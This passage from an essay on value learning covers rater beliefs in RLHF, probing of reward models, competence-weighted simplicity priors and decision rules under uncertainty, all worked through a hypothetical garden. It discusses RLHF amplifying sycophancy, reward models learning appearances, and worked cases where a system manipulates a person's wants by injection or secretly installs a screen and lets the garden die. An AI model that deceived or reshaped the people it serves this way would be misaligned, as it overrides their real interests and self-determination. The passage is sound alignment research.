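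The standard method assumes that the rater sees everything instead of modeling her beliefs, so it gives 0.9 to every garden that looks green, as in the second row of the table. It would also learn a reward for green views from a rater who cared only about green views, so its result is no evidence about which kind of person supplied the ratings.

Lang and colleagues tested whether modelling the rater's beliefs helps, using four versions of the software examples and a simulated rater. The standard method failed in all four. A method that modelled the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, but one of those successes was luck, because the feedback did not fully determine the reward.

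Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, modeled human beliefs more realistically. Nobody holds a probability for every possible history of the world, so they represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. If a rater thinks a robot hand grasped a ball, her approval should count in favour of grasping, whether or not the hand actually grasped it.

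Ana's garden has two features, "alive" and "looks green". A rater who sees a green photograph believes (1, 1), and one who sees a brown photograph believes (0, 0). A reward of 1 for being alive, 1 for looking green, or a half for each gives a total of 1 for the green photograph and 0 for the brown one, so the ratings can't distinguish them. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if adding and rescaling the rater's beliefs can produce every combination of features that could occur. Here they can't produce (0, 1), a dead garden that looks green. Someone could add that case by describing or simulating such a garden, telling the rater that it is dead, and asking for a rating.

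Her answer would settle the matter only if she judges by what she wants. The proof assumes that she does, so it takes the planner as given. The correction for the robot hand also assumes that she wants the ball grasped, not just a video of success. Lang and Forré offer theory and propose using large AI models to represent people's beliefs, but they report no experiment.

Sometimes the learner lacks information, rather than the rater. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a reward model that never sees the true state and, like Hibbard's agents, estimates it from its whole history of observations. The paper's bound on the resulting error includes one term that shrinks as people make more comparisons and another, from mistakes in the learner's world model, that does not. If that world model is wrong about how screens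 work, more ratings will not correct it.

Raters can skew the learned reward even when they know all the relevant facts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour answers that affirm their own position, the learned reward favours agreement. Training the AI on that reward can then strengthen the bias towards agreement. Ana may prefer to hear that her garden is healthy because she enjoys hearing it or because she believes it is true.

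### Does a network learn the state behind its reward?

A network that doesn't track whether the garden is alive can't reward that fact. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether networks learn hidden facts like this when their reward depends on them. Each network received a sequence of symbols, about half of which it chose and the rest of which were random. Every symbol changed the state of a small hidden machine, called an automaton. The network earned a reward only if the machine finished in certain states.

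Allchin knew each machine's rules, so he could compute the best possible score. He also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the machine's state from the network's internal activity. This let him measure how well the network scored separately from how well its internal activity encoded the state.

Some machines' states are harder to track than others. Suppose a remote control has a single button that switches Ana's view between the window and a screen. An observer has to count every press to know which she faces, because each press reverses the view. If the remote instead has one button for the window and another for the screen, the observer needs to know only the last press. The first remote is a permutation automaton, in which no input takes two different states to the same next state.

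Allchin tried 153 new automata. The probe failed to recover the state well enough for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and for 20 of the 50 others. The networks did represent these states when he trained them on the states directly, so the failures came from learning through reward alone rather than from the networks' size.

Most of the networks that failed to learn the state also scored poorly, and only two of these 106 reached 85 per cent of the best possible score. But these machines offered few good shortcuts, so the result doesn't show that a reward model must track the true state to perform well. An ordinary window offers a perfect shortcut, because a network that tracks only greenness will match every rating of Ana's garden. The digit experiment is closer to her case because colour offered a similar shortcut there.

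A network can also represent the state without using it well. On one task, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, but the network achieved only 41 per cent of the best possible score. On a similar task, Allchin altered the activity that seemed to represent the state. The network changed its action as expected in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 per cent after random alterations. So a probe that finds "the garden is dead" inside a reward model would not prove that the model's score depends on that information.

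The probe did better when the network had better observations. On a counter with five states, it beat guessing by 14 points when an extra symbol carried only noise, by 38 when the symbol revealed the state one time in ten, and by 47 when the network also had to predict the symbol. A neighbour who looks over Ana's fence one day in ten might similarly help a reward model. The comparison is loose, because these networks were agents choosing actions in very small worlds, and an exact rule supplied their rewards.

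### People and networks on the same task

People's preference for simple explanations may differ from a network's. In an online experiment, researchers showed 202 people a cluster of dots and two shapes, and asked which shape the dots had come from. One shape was more flexible. For example, a line can account for dots in more places than a single point can, so an ideal reasoner needs stronger evidence before choosing the line. The researchers measured how much weight people gave to four kinds of flexibility, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means giving it the ideal weight. The average weights were 4.66 for the number of dimensions, 2.21 for a measure based on the shape's curvature, 1.12 for its boundaries and 0.23 for its overall size.

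The researchers then asked another 201 people only which shape was closer to the centre of the dots, a question to which flexibility is irrelevant. The preference persisted, at 2.29, 2.27, 0.89 and 0.19. Neural networks, by contrast, came close to the ideal weights when trained on the first question and gave flexibility almost no weight when trained on the second.

Simplicity here depends on how many observations a hypothesis could explain, not on program length. Even so, the results suggest that the same evidence about Ana may lead people and networks to different accounts of her. A person might favour the less flexible account without being asked to, whereas a network's bias could change with its training task. Neither tendency shows what Ana wants, since the people in the experiment were explaining dots, not choosing between a living garden and a view of one.

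### Whose experience would it be?

A reward model that scores how things look may not have learned an experience-based reward for Ana. Suppose raters in another city judge photographs of her garden. The model could learn to reward gardens that are alive, gardens that look green in photographs, or gardens that look green to Ana. If it rewards gardens that look green in photographs, someone could edit the photographs and the reward would stay high even when the garden looks brown to her. A system that followed this reward would not be pursuing either thing Ana might want, a living garden or one that looks green to her.

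The experiments with digits, automata and simulated raters used labels or rewards that researchers had defined in advance, so they could show when a network had learned the wrong one. For Ana, the right reward isn't known, and none of the experiments measured anyone's pleasure or tested whether a person wanted an outcome beyond the experience of it. A researcher could train reward models on her choices and then test them on a dead garden behind a screen. A high score would show that the model favours the green view, but the researcher would still need another way to find out whether Ana does.

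## What must be added to simplicity to choose between the readings?

The smallest useful addition is a label, which tells the observer that some particular thing people do is a mistake, or that it is something they want. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, shows how many labels even a tiny case needs. A person bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules make it best to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. Before the auctioneer announces whether it is milk or dark, he mentions a high or a low number at random. Suppose these are her bids (the prices are invented):

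| | High number | Low number |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | £9 | £7 |
| Dark | £7 | £5 |

The obvious account is that milk is worth £8 to her and dark £6, and that anchoring moves her bid by £1 towards the number she has just heard. She may instead enjoy naming a number close to that one, in which case the £1 is part of what she wants. She may also prefer dark chocolate. The auctioneer describes milk as "sweet" and dark as "sour". If those words raise her bid for milk by £2 and lower her bid for dark by £2, she could value dark at £8 and milk at £6 and still bid exactly as in the table. The words could bias her bids, or they could change how much she enjoys the chocolate.

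That makes two accounts of the number and three of the chocolate, so six pairs of planner and reward produce the same bids. Labelling anchoring a mistake leaves three pairs. Labelling the effect of the words a mistake too leaves two, which differ in which chocolate she likes.

More experiments give only limited help in choosing between the readings. Suppose the bidder can choose which number the auctioneer mentions. If she enjoys naming numbers close to it, she should choose a low one so that she gets this pleasure at a low price. If she has an anchoring bias and knows it, she should choose the number she already meant to bid. But even if she chooses that number, we can keep the enjoyment account by adding that she also enjoys naming her true valuation when asked. Armstrong points out that this addition looks contrived only because we already assume that people want money and are fairly good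 at getting it. He also expects the fully rational account to stay simpler than the true one however many experiments we run, but this depends on the unproved half of his work with Mindermann.

### Labels in use

Some software already contains such labels. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015) treat inferring preferences as planning in reverse, working back from a person's choices to what the person wants. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work can identify particular biases, such as overweighting the near future, while inferring the person's preferences.

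Suppose watering takes Ana 1 unit of effort right away and gives her 1.8 units of benefit the next day. She discounts anything d days away by dividing its value by 1 + d. On Sunday, Monday's effort counts as 0.5 and Tuesday's benefit as 0.6, so she plans to water. On Monday, the effort counts as 1 and the benefit as 0.9, so she puts it off. If this went on for a month, a model that allowed only for random slips would imply that the garden isn't worth the effort to her. A model that includes her bias can explain why she keeps planning to water. But the 1.8 units could come from a living garden or from a green view, so including the bias corrects that error without helping to choose between the two rewards.

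A label can separate the readings only if it covers a case in which they differ. "Ana loses something if a stranger secretly replaces her window with a screen" would do, but it states the answer. A more general rule is less circular. For example, we could count people's anger when they learn the truth as evidence that they had already lost something they wanted. We can try this rule on forged paintings and unfaithful spouses before applying it to Ana. Someone who thinks that people want only experiences will reject the rule, because on that view the loss began when Ana found out.

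*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains why rules like this can feel like observations. People instinctively interpret one another in much the same way, so their interpretation seems to be part of the world. This shared instinct is a good source of labels where people agree. They agree that forgetting to water is a mistake, but they disagree in surveys about experience machines.

### Two algorithms for one call

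One could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, the two remaining tens, would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and sends the money to the winner.

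She may be following either of two algorithms. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half, because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the rewards behind the two algorithms are exact opposites, but both algorithms lead her to call. We could tell which reward she has if we knew which algorithm she was following.

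It would do so only if we knew what its variables stood for. With the variable names removed, the second algorithm computes a number x from Bob's behaviour and calls if x is below a half. The same code describes Alice trying to lose if x is the chance that she will win, and trying to win if x is the chance that Bob will. We could find out which chance x is by comparing it with the results of many hands, since Alice's chance of winning is high when Bob's is low.

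Ana's case is harder because the two candidates, a living garden and a green view, occur together at an ordinary window. Suppose neuroscientists found a quantity v in her brain that her choices tend to increase, and v was high when both were present. A secret screen would leave v high on both readings, so the researchers would have to tell her about it. If v then fell, it could not simply be a measure of how green her view is.

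It might still be a forecast of pleasure, if she expects the knowledge to spoil the view. But here her brain could provide evidence that her behaviour cannot. A hedonistic account that copies her behaviour exactly needs a belief about how each action will feel. If Ana's brain reaches its decisions without such a belief, the hedonistic account is wrong about how she decides. To find out, the researchers would first have to recognise a belief about feelings in a pattern of neural activity, which is the same difficulty they had with x.

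### Simple goals, competently pursued

Some researchers score each possible reward on two counts: how simple it is, and how good the person is at obtaining it. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted a definition of welfare for a purely physical world. He used cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, in which nothing is marked in advance as a person or a want. He treats a utility function u, which assigns a value to every possible history of the world, as a hypothesis about why a structure s exists: someone chose s in order to maximise u. Bayes' rule then gives

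P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

Here P(u) is a simplicity prior, and P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise u would pick structure s. If very many structures would serve u equally well, each has only a small chance of being picked. This prevents us from concluding that everything has the goal of increasing entropy just because entropy tends to increase no matter what anyone does.

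Let s be Ana. If only living plants look green, a structure that serves one of her rewards serves the other equally well, so only the prior distinguishes the two rewards. If shops sell screens and green paint, more structures can provide a green view. Suppose 1,000 structures would be as good as Ana at keeping the garden alive and 4,000 would be as good at keeping the view green. A chooser who picked uniformly at random among the structures suited to the goal would be four times as likely to pick Ana if the goal were a living garden than if it were a green view, a difference of 2 bits.

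Oesterheld defines the welfare of s as the average of all the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. With equal priors and the 4-to-1 evidence above, a dead garden behind a screen would give Ana a welfare of 0.2. Oesterheld thinks nothing exists apart from the structure itself, so he doesn't regard such a figure as a guess about a hidden true utility.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel define competence more directly in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They ask how often a policy drawn at random would do at least as well as the agent's own. Rewritten for rewards instead of losses, and measured in bits, their score for Ana's competence at obtaining U is

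g = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as Ana's at U).

If one policy in 1,024 does as well as hers, g is 10. *PreDCA*, named after Kosoy's later proposal for aligning an AI with its user, discusses a formula that combines g with a simplicity prior. The formula makes the probability of U proportional to 2^(g − K(U)), where K(U) is the description length of U, so the most probable candidate has the highest g − K(U).

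A reader asks there what "random" means. He suggests that if every sequence of actions is equally likely, the winning reward could be "act exactly as this copy of my brain would". The figures below show why, assuming that Ana's policy covers 1,000 choices among four actions, that the shortest program for it is 300 bits long, and that a reward for a living garden takes 100 bits. The other three rewards come from the degenerate pairs, and the lengths exclude their short wrappers.

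| Reward | K(U) | Score, all sequences equally likely | Score, simple policies more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living garden | 100 | 1,000 − 100 = 900 | 250 − 100 = 150 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R_π, "do what Ana does" | 300 | 2,000 − 300 = 1,700 | 300 − 300 = 0 |
| −R_π | 300 | 0 − 300 = −300 | 0 − 300 = −300 |

Only Ana's own policy satisfies R_π perfectly. A sequence of 1,000 random choices would match it with probability 4^(−1,000), or 2^(−2,000), so compared with random choices she looks extremely competent under R_π. If policies are instead drawn from a simplicity prior, hers turns up about once in 2^300 draws, and R_π gains no more in competence than it loses in length. The garden reward then wins if the shortest policy that looks after the garden as well as Ana does takes 250 bits.

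This addition removes all three degenerate rewards by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. That is a normative assumption, and it can make a systematic mistake look like a want. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal to build a similar score into an AI, argues that a lower g will explain irrationality better than adding odd exceptions to the reward. That holds only when an exception adds more bits to the reward than it adds to g. If Ana waters every second day because she forgets that the garden dries out, changing her reward to "wet every second day" might add 15 bits to the reward and 40 to g. The score would then improve by 25 bits by treating her forgetfulness as a preference. The proposal acknowledges that someone would have to tune the balance between simplicity and competence, perhaps on simpler agents, and that people may be bad at pursuing the goals they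 would endorse.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a related method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which combines a simplicity prior over utility functions with a model of an agent that usually picks the best action. The method estimates whether a system is an agent or "just a device". The indifferent pair represents Ana as a device, so a finding that she is an agent would count against that pair. This finding would not by itself determine which of her two rewards she has.

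### Does competence separate Ana's two rewards?

Where only living plants look green, Ana's g is the same for both of her rewards, so the odds depend on length alone. Another commenter on *PreDCA* makes this point about happiness. One reward values certain chemical states in the brain, and a second, more complicated one doesn't count the happiness of a brain in a vat. The commenter argues that people do about equally well on both compared with random policies, so the simpler chemical reward is more likely.

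But the two rewards may not be equally hard to obtain. Suppose that the chemical reward takes 400 bits and the richer one 500, and that matching human performance on the richer one takes a policy of at least 2,000 bits. If drugs or vats offer a shortcut, a policy of 1,850 bits might match human performance on the chemical reward. The scores are then 1,450 for the chemical reward and 1,500 for the richer one. If we assume that people are competent, their leaving an easy route to pleasant experiences unused is evidence against the experience-based reading.

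Unlike the earlier additions, this one can separate the two readings without anyone labelling the disputed case. But Ana may have no screen because she has never heard of them, and her ignorance would then wrongly count as evidence that she cares about plants.

How a theory represents wants can also affect which reading is simpler. In Kosoy and Appel's framework, a "selfish" agent's losses depend only on what it observes. For an agent that cares about states it cannot observe, Kosoy and Appel add a rule for how those states change and a rule for what the agent observes in each one. If K(U) includes those rules, experience-based rewards regain the advantage they had when each reward had to contain its own world model. The framework also requires that running more computations in the universe never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, death must then be the worst possible outcome, so the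 framework cannot represent an Ana who would rather see nothing than a brown garden. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory, and writes that every solution she knows of requires accepting a strange philosophical consequence.

### When the view and the garden come apart

The remaining evidence is what Ana does and says when she can have the view without the garden. Its strength depends on how well planning errors can explain her choices. Suppose that on the outcome-based reading she always refuses a screen. On the experience-based reading, there is a 1 in 5 chance that she has a settled distrust of screens and always refuses them, and otherwise she refuses one offer in ten by mistake. The probability that she refuses a first offer on the experience-based reading is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so one refusal favours the outcome-based reading by 3.6 to 1. Two refusals favour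 it by 4.8 to 1. Further refusals can never raise the ratio above 5 to 1, or 2.3 bits, because a settled distrust of screens would lead her to refuse every time too.

Random slips average out over many offers, but a systematic error doesn't. Testing for a systematic error requires changing the offer so that the error would lead to a different choice, and each suspected error needs its own test. A free trial with a friend's screen should weaken distrust. If Ana learns that she has been living behind a screen for years, attachment to what she has should make her keep it. The reversed experience-machine surveys tested for that bias in this way.

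We can also separate what happens to the garden from what Ana believes about it. Suppose she is moving abroad for good. For £100, a gardener will keep the plants alive, but she will never hear about it and will come to assume that they died. For £10, she can take a pill that convinces her they are thriving, but they will die. Either way, she will forget having chosen. If she cares only about her experiences, she should take the pill.

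If she pays for the gardener, a hedonist can reply that she found the thought of choosing the pill too painful. Avoiding that pain must then be worth at least £90 to her. If she still pays when the gardener's price rises to £1,000, avoiding it must be worth at least £990, which seems absurd for a moment's discomfort. Yet a number eleven times as large takes only about three and a half more bits to write down, so a simplicity prior barely penalises it. To rule it out, we need an assumption about how strong such feelings can plausibly be.

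Ana's considered statements raise the same issue. Suppose that, when calm and fully informed, she says she would want the garden to live even if she could never see it. If we think there is a 90 per cent chance she would say this if it were true, and a 60 per cent chance she would say it if it were false because it sounds admirable, her statement favours the outcome-based reading by 1.5 to 1. If we lower the second figure to 10 per cent, it favours that reading by 9 to 1. Asking her again adds little if vanity would produce the same answer each time. Asking her after she has heard the best arguments on both sides, in several different orders, would help more.

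Assuming that such statements are usually right would distinguish between the readings for most people who make them, but it would lead to the wrong reading for anyone who is sincerely mistaken about herself.

### Why a small doubt can favour interference

A system that serves Ana may have to act before anyone has settled what she wants. The usual advice is to weigh each possibility by its probability, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that following this advice can lead the system to change the person. Suppose the system can leave Ana alone or give her an injection that makes her perfectly pursue any reward the system chooses. Her behaviour after the injection fits two accounts. In the first, the injection has overridden her real reward, which is unchanged. In the second, which has a small probability ε, she really does want what she now pursues once she has had the injection.

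If she plans well, leaving her alone yields V, the most she can get under her real reward. The injection yields

ε · V_new + (1 − ε) · W,

where V_new is the most she can get under the new reward and W is what her new behaviour is worth under the real one. The system can choose a new reward that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the old one.

Let V be 0.9 a day, the value of a living garden minus the effort of watering. The system injects a wish to hum while watering, worth 1 for each day she does both. She still waters, so W is also 0.9. If ε is 1 per cent, the injection yields 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.901 a day, which is more than 0.9. The yield would still exceed 0.9 if humming tired her slightly and reduced W to 0.899.

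The gain is tiny because Armstrong and Mindermann keep all rewards between −1 and 1. Without that limit, the system could inject a wish to stare at a wall, worth 1,000 a day. Even if the garden died and W fell to 0, the expected reward would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize outweighs a tiny probability.

If Ana plans badly, the system has a reason to interfere even when ε is zero. The forgetful Ana averages 0.45 a day, and an injection that made her pursue her own reward perfectly would raise this to 0.9. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of an earlier argument that robots should not blindly obey irrational people. They add that their formalism cannot represent mental integrity or self-determination, so the injection counts as a pure benefit.

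Kosoy's proposal would block the humming injection by inferring people's rewards only as they were before the AI existed, so a wish that the AI had created would not count. The proposal does not protect Ana from a screen, because the uncertainty about what she wanted existed before the AI did.

### Cautious rules and what they cost

Suppose there is a drought. Watering lowers the daily reward by 0.1, whoever does it. The garden has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if Ana waters by hand and an 80 per cent chance if the system runs a sprinkler. A secret screen doesn't lower the reward directly, but it shades the plants, which reduces their chance of surviving with the sprinkler to 70 per cent. The table gives the expected daily reward on each reading.

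| What the system does | She wants a living garden | She wants a green view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sprinkler | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Secret screen, no watering | 0 | 1 |
| Sprinkler and secret screen | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A system that maximises expected reward will choose the sprinkler alone if the probability of the experience-based reading is below 1/3, and both devices if the probability is between 1/3 and 6/7. Above 6/7, the system will install only the screen and let the garden die. A simplicity prior that favoured the experience-based reading by just 3 bits would push its probability above 6/7.

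One cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst result is best. It selects the sprinkler, which guarantees 0.7. If Ana wants only the view, she gets 0.3 a day less from the sprinkler than she would from the screen.

A second rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. The sprinkler could fall 0.3 short of the best action and the screen alone 0.7 short, but using both devices falls only 0.1 short on either reading. This rule therefore selects both devices, with the secret screen as insurance. Its choice also depends on how we scale the rewards. Oesterheld notes that u and 2u represent the same preferences, although the second counts for more in a sum. If we multiply the green-view column by 10, using both devices could fall 1 short, while the screen alone still falls at most 0.7 short, so the rule selects the screen alone and the garden dies. If we instead divide that column by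 10, the first rule's choice changes too, because using both devices then has the best worst result.

A third rule is to reject any action that is worse than doing nothing on either reading. This doesn't require comparing one reading's numbers with the other's, so rescaling them has no effect. The rule excludes the screen without watering but permits the other options, including the sprinkler with a secret screen.

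The third rule also becomes useless if the list of readings includes bizarre rewards, so normative assumptions must remove those first. Suppose we add the possibility that Ana wants the garden dead. On that reading, doing nothing is worth 0.4 and the sprinkler only 0.1, so the rule forbids the sprinkler. It also forbids both kinds of screen, so the system does nothing. On either of the serious readings, Ana loses the 0.3 a day that the sprinkler would have added.

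None of these rules penalizes the secrecy, because neither column subtracts anything for deceiving Ana. A further rule could forbid the system from installing anything that she has not accepted after a full explanation. She would then have the sprinkler, and a screen only if she asked for one. If she wants nothing but a green view and refuses the screen because she distrusts salesmen, she loses the extra 0.2 a day that a secret screen would have given her.
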